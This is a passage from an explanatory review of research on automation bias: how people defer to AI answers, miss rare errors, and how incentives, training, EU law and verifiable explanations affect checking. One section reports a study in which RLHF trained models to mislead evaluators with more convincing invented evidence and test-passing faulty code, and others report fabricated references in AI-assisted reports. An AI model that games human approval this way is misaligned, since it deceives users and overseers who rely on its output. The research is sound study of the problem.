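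People without AI solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Chatbot users rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without AI. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to get more problems on which the chatbot was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the experiment recorded people's answers, not how much they thought about them. The chatbot's wrong answers were also ones people tend to reach by themselves, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 79.8% rate of following wrong answers.

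In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. They solved fewer problems, but there was no reliable evidence that they were worse at deciding which of the chatbot's answers to follow. They followed 72% of its wrong answers, compared with 75% for people with unlimited time. This counts against the idea that time pressure is a main cause of deference, at least for short problems.

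In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each answer whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among the other participants. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, 7.8% instead of 12.4%. Calculated from these overall rates, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while the bias toward accepting answers (c) fell only from 1.0 to 0.8. Pay and feedback mainly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, more than they made people suspicious of every answer.

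#### Giving up "I don't know"

Unlike the experiments above, the five in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured whether people would rather not answer. The researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or say that they didn't know. The AI advice came from a model called Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it almost always got these questions wrong.

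In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 3%. The other four experiments showed the same pattern. The table shows results from the last two experiments, in which some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right answers, no AI | Right answers, with AI |
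|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no pay | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, pay | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, no pay | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically, pay | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the experiments without pay that measured accuracy, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. So the AI replaced some answers that people would have got right, as well as leading them to guess when they would otherwise have declined. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence without pay was 30 out of 100 when people had no AI and 76 when they had it.

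Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. When advice was available on request, paid participants with AI answered 16% of the questions correctly, declined to answer 8% and got 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about half a cent per question.

People rarely declined, and the rate was about the same whether they had to ask for the advice or saw it automatically. This matters for AI summaries in search engines, which people see without asking.

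### Doctors and other experts

Many studies of automation bias use participants who know little about the task and have no stake in it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that didn't find automation bias, experts did tasks that fitted their own work. Three other studies that matched experts to tasks in this way found only weak evidence of it.

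Expertise doesn't always protect people from automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists reading mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, although less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them.

Doctors who use chatbots can be misled too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of voluntary AI use. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI.

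The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the errors affected three of the six cases, and that average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% with the flawed suggestions and 84.9% with the good ones. The gap was larger for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, which was 18.3 percentage points less accurate in the group that received errors.

AI-Rx attributes the lower accuracy to "AI exposure", but both groups could consult the AI. The trial shows that physicians do worse with bad advice than with good advice, as would anyone who uses advice at all. Because no group worked without AI, the trial can't show whether the bad advice made physicians less accurate than they would have been alone, or whether they only lacked the help the other group received.

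### Bias or sensible reliance?

A person who always follows a highly accurate AI will follow all of its wrong answers, but may still be making the best use of it. Suppose a person gets 46% of problems right alone, as people without AI did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Suppose also that an AI gets 90% right and that its errors are independent of the person's. The AI is right and the person wrong on 0.90 × 0.54 = 48.6% of problems, while the person is right and the AI wrong on 0.46 × 0.10 = 4.6%. When only one of them is right, it is the AI about 91% of the time.

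Even if the AI is right only half the time, these figures are 27% and 23%, so the AI is still slightly more likely to be right. Someone who can check the answer, as in the bat-and-ball problem, can do better than either rule. But someone who can't check it should usually follow whichever source is more accurate.

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to an AI is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. With the chatbot right half the time, participants with access to it would have solved about 51% of the problems, compared with 46% for people without it. If people behaved the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, access would help them as long as the AI was right more than 36% of the time. Most AI systems in use today are far more reliable than that on short reasoning problems.

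Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible reliance because the AI was almost always wrong, but participants didn't know this and nothing in the experiments revealed it. The researchers also put their questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were frequently right on the others. Someone who has learned from using such models that AI is often right about films has some reason to believe its next answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether AI advice reduces "I don't know" answers as much when the advice is usually right.

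People may also miss an AI's errors because they don't know enough to spot them. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of the wrong figures that contained a misspelled or invented number, but only 31% of those that were wrong under the rules for reporting emissions. Another of the AI's figures was right, but only someone who understood the rules would recognise why, and 79% of participants rejected it. Not knowing the rules led people to accept wrong figures and to reject a right one, so these mistakes did not come from a bias towards the AI. Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without the AI's suggestions, so they can't say how many of the other errors the suggestions caused.

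To show a bias, an experiment needs a group working without the aid, participants who know roughly how reliable the aid is, and better evidence that they can easily check. The simulator experiment met all three conditions. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't, so an instruction that contradicted the gauges had to be wrong. They still followed 65% of these instructions. The joystick task took up some of their attention, but students without the aid did the same task and missed almost nothing.

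Among the newer experiments, the clearest evidence of bias comes from Shaw and Nave's participants who received pay and feedback. Even with money at stake and feedback that could show them the chatbot made mistakes, they were right only 46% of the time when it was set to be wrong, compared with 64% on a question they had to answer without AI. The other participants had a smaller gap, with 31% right when the chatbot was wrong and 42% right alone. Pay and feedback made people reject more wrong answers, but it isn't clear that they reduced how much those answers lowered accuracy compared with working alone. This comparison is uncertain because each person answered only one question without AI.

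The chatbot, which was wrong half of the time, also brought no overall benefit to paid participants, who solved 63% of the problems with it and 64% without it. It did help unpaid participants, who weren't trying as hard and solved 50% with it and 42% without it.

Pay had some effect, which suggests that some reliance comes from a lack of effort. But skipping a check is reasonable when an error has almost no consequences, as in an unpaid experiment. These studies may therefore be weak evidence of how a tenant who could lose thousands of dollars would behave.

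### Algorithm aversion

People can also reject an automated output because a machine produced it, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, summarised by Beck and colleagues, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became more reluctant to use it, even when it outperformed humans overall. For example, someone who abandons a system that is right 95% of the time for their own judgement, which is right 80% of the time, will make four times as many errors.

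The same person can show automation bias at one time and algorithm aversion at another, although the two seem to predict opposite behaviour. Someone may follow a system for months without checking it and then stop using it after one embarrassing mistake. Beck and colleagues' review suggests that task difficulty and the user's knowledge of AI help determine which tendency is stronger, and that experience can reduce distrust.

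How long people stay wary after seeing an error is uncertain. Anthis and colleagues found that people used an AI less after seeing more errors. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, three errors at the start had no clear effect, but participants received no feedback, so those who missed the errors had no reason to change their minds. In the coding experiment described earlier, the extra vigilance that followed a visible failure seemed to fade after one success.

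Studies of advice from other people give another reason to doubt that deference is universal. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, although moving halfway would make them more accurate. Their own participants seemed to give advice too much weight, but they may have had no estimate of their own to defend, since few people remember details such as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

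### Remedies aimed at the user

#### Pay and accountability

Paying for accuracy has had mixed results. In Marcoccia and colleagues' study, participants paid for accuracy asked the AI for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and gave more correct answers when they had AI. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants and found no meaningful effect. The bonus was only £0.75, and most people had little chance of winning it. Participants may also have been doing their best already on a difficult task, in which case a bonus could not have made up for not knowing the emissions rules.

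Feedback may have a stronger effect than money, but Shaw and Nave tested the two only in combination. Feedback also requires someone who knows the right answer, and the tenant won't find out that the summary was wrong until the landlord sends a bill for the roof.

Holding people accountable has also had mixed results. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which people made fewer commission errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers looked for this correlation afterwards, and it may exist because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

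#### Training and reminders

Skitka's report to NASA describes a second simulator experiment, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group only that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another that they had to. They also told a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

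Students who had heard about the two errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions. Those who knew only that they could verify followed 3.84, and those who were ordered to verify followed 3.31. The training reduced commission errors by about a third but had no effect on omission errors. Neither the word "Verify" on the screen nor a second person made a significant difference to either kind of error.

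A plausible reason for the difference is that a wrong instruction gives people something specific to check, and someone who has learned about commission errors may remember to look at the right gauge. An omission gives them no such prompt, so they would have to keep watching all the gauges as if the aid weren't there. Similarly, a tenant who has heard about automation bias may look up clause 14 because the summary mentions it, but still not read the clauses the summary leaves out.

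Bad advice lowered the physicians' scores even though they had all taken the 20-hour course. Because the trial included no physicians who hadn't taken it, it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course.

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice, such as writing down their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these in 2021 with 199 people and a simulated AI. Depending on the design, participants had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These steps reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

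Newer results suggest that there are limits to how much it helps to have people judge for themselves first or to make them ask for advice. In Dong and colleagues' study, participants scored every teaching video first but still missed more than half of the altered scores. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people had to ask for advice to see it. Most did, and the requirement did little to preserve "I don't know" answers.

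People who decide before seeing the AI's answer have a record of what they thought before it influenced them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built this into a diagnostic system and tested it in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis. Clinicians who work this way can see when the AI disagrees with them, which is a reason to look at the case again. If they see the AI's advice first, they may never form a conflicting opinion.

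Writing down an answer before reading the AI's helps only people who can form an opinion. If a tenant doesn't know whether their lease allows subletting, writing down a guess would add little. Before reading the AI's answer, they could instead write "I don't know" and decide what would settle the question, such as the wording of a particular clause.

### Automation bias in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text). High-risk is a legal category that includes systems for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, so the article doesn't cover a tenant who asks a general chatbot about a lease. Developers must supply high-risk systems in a way that helps overseers remember that they may accept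 outputs too readily. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on developers, the Act neglects a system's design and context of use as causes of automation bias. Awareness of the bias may not be enough to prevent it, since learning about it reduced commission errors but not omission errors in the second simulator experiment. However, Article 14 calls for suitable interface tools, which developers could use to make checking easier.

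When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The pairs in Skitka's second experiment made as many errors as people working alone, but they monitored the same screen together. Two people who judge a match separately can't rely on each other in the same way, although both may still defer to the system.

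None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment earlier that year postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

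## How many errors get through

People accept some wrong outputs however carefully they check. The number depends on how often the AI makes mistakes and what share of them people catch. Someone who catches a smaller share of errors than before can still end up with more accurate work if the AI has improved enough.

### From error rate to undetected errors

Let e be the AI's error rate, d the user's detection rate and f the false alarm rate. A share e of the outputs is wrong, and the user misses a share 1 − d of those, so the wrong outputs they accept make up e(1 − d) of the total. The remaining 1 − e are right, and the user accepts a share 1 − f of them. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

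e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs from each of two models. All the rates are invented, and the false alarm rate is 5% for both models.

| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the user catches | 60 | 6 |
| Errors the user accepts | 40 | 14 |
| Right outputs the user accepts | 855 | 931 |
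| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 4.5% | 1.5% |

With the better model, the user catches half as large a share of the errors, but only about a third as many get through. Even if the user stopped checking, 20 errors would get through instead of 40. But a lower detection rate could outweigh a smaller improvement in the model. If the error rate fell only to 5% and the detection rate fell to 10%, 45 errors would get through.

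People may also use a better model more often. In 3,000 outputs from the better model, 42 errors would get through, slightly more than in 1,000 from the weaker one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which discusses AI output in areas where errors have severe consequences, gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI helps people submit three times as many applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful applications it approves rises by half.

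### Why people may catch a smaller share of rare errors

People are more likely to miss a target in an image when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured it with a task similar to screening X-rayed baggage. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% or fewer did.

The effect also occurs in real work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in one session, where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than in that session.

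Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people respond faster when targets are rare, and many of their misses are hasty responses that they correct if they get the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed the misses mainly to mind wandering. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that many attempts to reduce the effect have had little success.

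Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily help either. In Epping and colleagues' study, the students who missed 51% of rare cancerous cells did even worse when the researchers took the majority verdict of seven people. If each person is more likely than not to miss a cell, a majority is even more likely to miss it.

When errors are rare, people may mainly require more doubt before they reject an output, as earlier research on the effect suggests. In that case, false alarms should fall too. The user in the table has a sensitivity of about 1.9 with the weaker model. If they kept that sensitivity while catching only 30% of the better model's errors, they would reject about 8 right outputs instead of 49. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong would hardly change, at 1.4%, but the user would spend much less effort redoing correct work.

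How many errors people miss can depend as much on how common errors seem as on how common they are. In a later experiment by Epping and colleagues, 20% of the cells that people labelled were cancerous, and people received feedback on a separate set of images mixed in with them. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were. Planting extra errors in AI output and telling checkers whether they caught them might similarly help them miss fewer errors, though it would probably also lead to more false alarms.

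#### Evidence from text and code

No experiment yet seems to show the prevalence effect in people checking AI text or code. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that more accurate output can be harder to verify, but its evidence is about human inspectors missing rare targets.

The closest evidence comes from news headlines. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, people saw news feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more and faster mistakes on whichever kind was rarer. In an earlier version of this research, Orchinik (2024) found that people who had seen many true headlines were more likely to believe a false one. People who are used to correct AI answers may well react the same way, at least when they judge an answer by reading it. The headline experiments are weaker evidence about people who open a source or run the code.

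*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI coding agents proposed to public software projects in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

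Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to approving the agents' work and inspected it less. But they didn't measure how many bugs reviewers missed, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Approval did follow each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is some evidence that updates to the agents didn't cause the change.

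#### When checking less makes sense

A user may also catch a smaller share of errors when the model improves, because they have less reason to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a user who keeps checking for as long as another minute is worth the time. In one example, an error takes ten minutes to repair if the user finds it and takes up 600 minutes later if they don't, so finding it saves 590 minutes. Finding an error takes five minutes on average, so each minute spent checking an output that contains one has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding it. Another minute is therefore worthwhile only while the chance that an error remains is above 5/590, or about 0.85%.

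If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, this user checks each output for about 12 minutes and catches 92% of the errors. If it is wrong 2% of the time, they check for about four minutes and catch 58%. In both cases, about 0.85% of the outputs contain an error the user misses. A better model saves the user time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point the user stops checking. This result assumes that the user knows the error rate and that more checking always has some chance of finding a remaining error.

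People who check work for an employer may have even less reason to stay alert. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that motivating people to oversee an AI can become more expensive as the AI gets more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version of this result for cases where pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work.

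Suppose a worker values the effort of a check at $1, and the check catches 60% of errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct result by six percentage points. A bonus for correct results would have to be at least $1/0.06, or about $17, to make the check worthwhile for the worker. At an error rate of 2%, the bonus would have to be about $83, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

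### The errors that remain are harder to spot

Checking removes obvious errors more often than subtle ones. Suppose that 60 of the weaker model's 100 errors are obvious and 40 are subtle, and that the user catches 90% of the obvious ones and 15% of the subtle ones. The user catches 54 obvious errors and 6 subtle ones, so 40 errors get through, 34 of them subtle. If a colleague with the same abilities checks the accepted outputs again, they will catch only about 10 of those 40, or 26%, compared with 60% in the first check.

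A better model can have the same effect. If it makes four obvious errors and 16 subtle ones, the same user, checking just as carefully, catches 3.6 + 2.4 = 6 of the 20, so the detection rate falls from 60% to 30%. Some programmers think this has happened with AI code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyses what software developers have written about the subject, lists polished code among the things that make reviewing harder. These are opinions, not measurements.

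#### Training on human approval

Training can also make a model's errors more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will approve. If people approve wrong answers that look right, the training rewards such answers.

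In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models that are long out of date. One model read questions about long passages, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes for each program, and could run the programs on their own tests.

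The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on their general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests, a reward that roughly matched how evaluators judged programs. The table shows how often evaluators accepted the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

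| Task and basis of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. Evaluators spent as much time as before on the answers and slightly more on the programs, so less effort doesn't explain the result. After training, the first model's arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The second model's faulty programs typically failed the evaluators' first test before training, but afterward some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

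When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. How far the findings apply to a current model therefore depends partly on how much its training rewarded approval rather than correctness.

Later studies support parts of this explanation. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, so a model trained on such judgements could gain approval without becoming more accurate. Faulty code that passes tests also remained hard to catch. Participants in a 2026 study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39% of these silent defects. However, neither study compared a model before and after training.

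### Learning only from the errors one notices

Users who judge an AI by the errors they notice will tend to underestimate its error rate, because the rate they see is e × d. With the better model in the table, they notice six errors in 1,000 outputs and may conclude that it is wrong 0.6% of the time, when the true figure is 2%. With the weaker model, they notice 6% instead of 10%. The better model therefore seems to make a tenth as many errors as the weaker one, but it actually makes a fifth as many, and about a third as many get through.

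This assumes that the user checks each rejected output and finds out which ones were correct. If they count all 55 rejected outputs from the better model as errors, they will estimate an error rate of 5.5%, which is far too high.

Anthis and colleagues tested how people respond to errors they do see. Participants watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone who expected the same success rate as in the demonstration, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents.

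Participants adjusted their bids in the right direction, but by less than the errors implied. This may be partly because they had to write their own prompts and expected to do worse than the demonstration. The experiment showed them every failure, along with a summary of the results, so it doesn't test what happens when people miss errors. Someone who was shown three failures but noticed only one would presumably bid about as much as the people who were shown one.

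People may give more weight to some of the errors they notice than to others. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), ratings of an AI that looked for people in images depended on both how many images had misses and whether the misses seemed plausible.

Underestimating the error rate can also make people stop checking. With the costs in Lijo's example, a user who believes the rate is 0.6% would check nothing, because that is below the 0.85% threshold. If the true rate is 2%, all 20 errors in 1,000 outputs would get through, instead of eight or nine.

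Lijo also tested the effect of a false belief about the error rate, but on an AI reviewer, so the results don't show how people would behave. The reviewer checked 40 drafts containing figures from company accounts, and 30% of the drafts had a wrong figure. When Lijo told it the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up no figures in 29 of the drafts, and 22.5% of the finished documents contained a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so the errors that got through were all in figures it hadn't looked up. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference.

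A more accurate estimate requires a random spot check that includes outputs the user has already accepted.

### Errors that people find later

Readers of the finished work find some of the errors that get through. In July 2025, an Australian government department published a welfare report that it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 to write. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media to errors in it (Newsday, 2025). The errors included three academic references that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). In early October, the department published a corrected version online that removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to a partial refund.

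The following month, Fortune (2025) reported that another Deloitte report, written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, appeared to contain fabricated research. The Deloitte report dated from May and cost just under $1.6 million.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from cases like these. If people produce N documents with AI, and outsiders later find a share r of the flawed ones that got through, the number of known cases is

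N × e × (1 − d) × r

Five known cases could mean 50 flawed documents if outsiders find one in ten, or 1,000 if they find one in 200. Nobody knows how many documents people wrote with AI in total. The share that outsiders find depends partly on the type of error. A specialist can discover an invented reference by looking it up, but finding a wrong figure in a table may require a new analysis. Outsiders also never see most internal documents. The database of court filings with invented citations has the same limitations.

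Researchers can come closer to measuring how often errors get through by examining documents whether or not anyone has complained about them. Yin's audit of references in scientific papers did this, but it covered only one kind of error and can't show how many invented references authors caught before publication.

A randomised trial can also show whether more errors get through with AI than without it. Lijo reanalysed a trial from early 2025 by the research organisation METR, in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In the 230 tasks with data on fixes made after other people had reviewed the work, these fixes took an average of 14.9 minutes when developers could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and the AI tools are now out of date.

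## Designing outputs that people can check

People would miss fewer errors if AI outputs were easier to check. An output is verifiable if its user can easily tell whether it is right. Its design should help people tell right outputs from wrong ones, which is different from making them trust the AI more. If every line of the tenant's lease summary carried a "verified" badge, the tenant would probably accept more of both the accurate and the inaccurate lines. In signal detection terms, a good design raises sensitivity, while the badge only shifts the decision criterion.

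### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

A check is worthwhile when p × d × L > c, so a designer can encourage checking by lowering its cost, c, or by raising d, the share of errors it finds. With the costs used earlier for invoices, a $4 check is worthwhile if more than 3.3% of invoices are wrong. If the AI showed the invoice line from which it copied each total, the check might cost only $1 of the sender's time and be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.8%.

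Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue roughly that people who receive an AI's answer weigh effort against benefits when choosing whether to do the task alone, verify the answer or accept it. On their account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes verifying much easier than doing the task. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as the task, people may accept the answer without checking it.

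The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw a highlighted path to the exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could spot the error just by following the path with their eyes.

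Showing people the AI's path through a maze made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, although the researchers had expected it to help in the 25 by 25 mazes. It reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take a long time to solve. In later experiments, the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. For example, a highlighted path takes less effort to check than a written list of directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for right ones.

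Answers to these mazes were unusually easy to check because the explanation always revealed any error. Real AI systems can give a wrong answer and a convincing argument for it.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached it. They list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without the explanations. The pattern fits their argument, but they classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known, which may have influenced their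 judgments.

A path through a maze, like a completed Sudoku, is slow to produce and quick to check. A valid path proves that there is a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a quotation in the lease summary can prove that the lease contains a clause, but not that the summary hasn't left another one out.

Later work shows that harder tasks don't always make explanations more useful. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones, the opposite of the maze result. Their explanations described which features of a case had influenced the AI. People who already have a good idea of the answer can notice that the AI relied on the wrong features, but the features don't prove to anyone else that the answer is right. In *The effects of explanations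 on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested explanations in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, though people finished faster.

### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, propose a measure of how well an AI's reasoning helps people judge its answers, which they call error verifiability. A rater first judges whether an answer is right without seeing the reasoning. A rater then judges it with the reasoning. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the verdict without the reasoning was right. They calculate the share of correct verdicts with the reasoning in each group, and average the four shares:

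v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_FN + v_FP + v_TN)

Here v_TP is the share for right answers that the rater had accepted without the reasoning, v_FN for right answers the rater had rejected, v_FP for wrong answers the rater had accepted, and v_TN for wrong answers the rater had rejected.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a rater accepts everything. Then 90% of the rater's verdicts are correct, but v_bal is ¼ (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0.5, the same as for guessing. A score of 1 would mean that verdicts with the reasoning were always correct.

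Zhu and colleagues used three small AI models as raters because they needed more judgements than they could collect from people. They compared the models with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition mathematics answers. The researchers describe the agreement as high, but it was only about 0.5 on the usual scale, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students' verdicts were 84% correct without the reasoning and 81% correct with it, so the reasoning gave them no measurable help.

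The researchers then rewrote the reasoning of three small models without changing their answers. Before this change, v_bal was between about 0.63 and 0.78. The table shows the range of changes in v_bal.

| Rewriting method | School maths | Competition maths | Academic questions | Questions about common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More formal wording | −0.040 to −0.015 | −0.003 to +0.028 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
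| Numbered steps | −0.047 to −0.017 | −0.010 to +0.030 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
| Simpler language | −0.080 to −0.058 | −0.017 to +0.020 | 0 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Comparison with other attempts | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Fact-check by a stronger model | not tested | not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Changing only the style had small and inconsistent effects, and made errors in school maths harder to judge. Comparing an answer with other attempts at the same problem helped with mathematics, because the rewritten reasoning showed where the attempts disagreed. It did not reliably help with factual questions. For those, the researchers split the reasoning into separate claims, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each one, and marked the doubtful ones in the text.

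The two successful methods added information from outside the original answer. They are forms of checks that users can already make, asking the model again or asking another model, so they share the weaknesses of those checks, such as missing errors that recur in every attempt. The largest gain was 0.086, so even these methods left many errors undetected.

### Linking quotations to their source

A program can check whether a quotation appears in a source much more reliably than it can check whether a claim is true. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses this kind of check to help people writing about climate change. An AI answered the writers' questions with quotations from a collection of 162 documents. A program then compared each quotation with its cited document and underlined the quotation in green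 for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking on a quotation opened the document at that passage.

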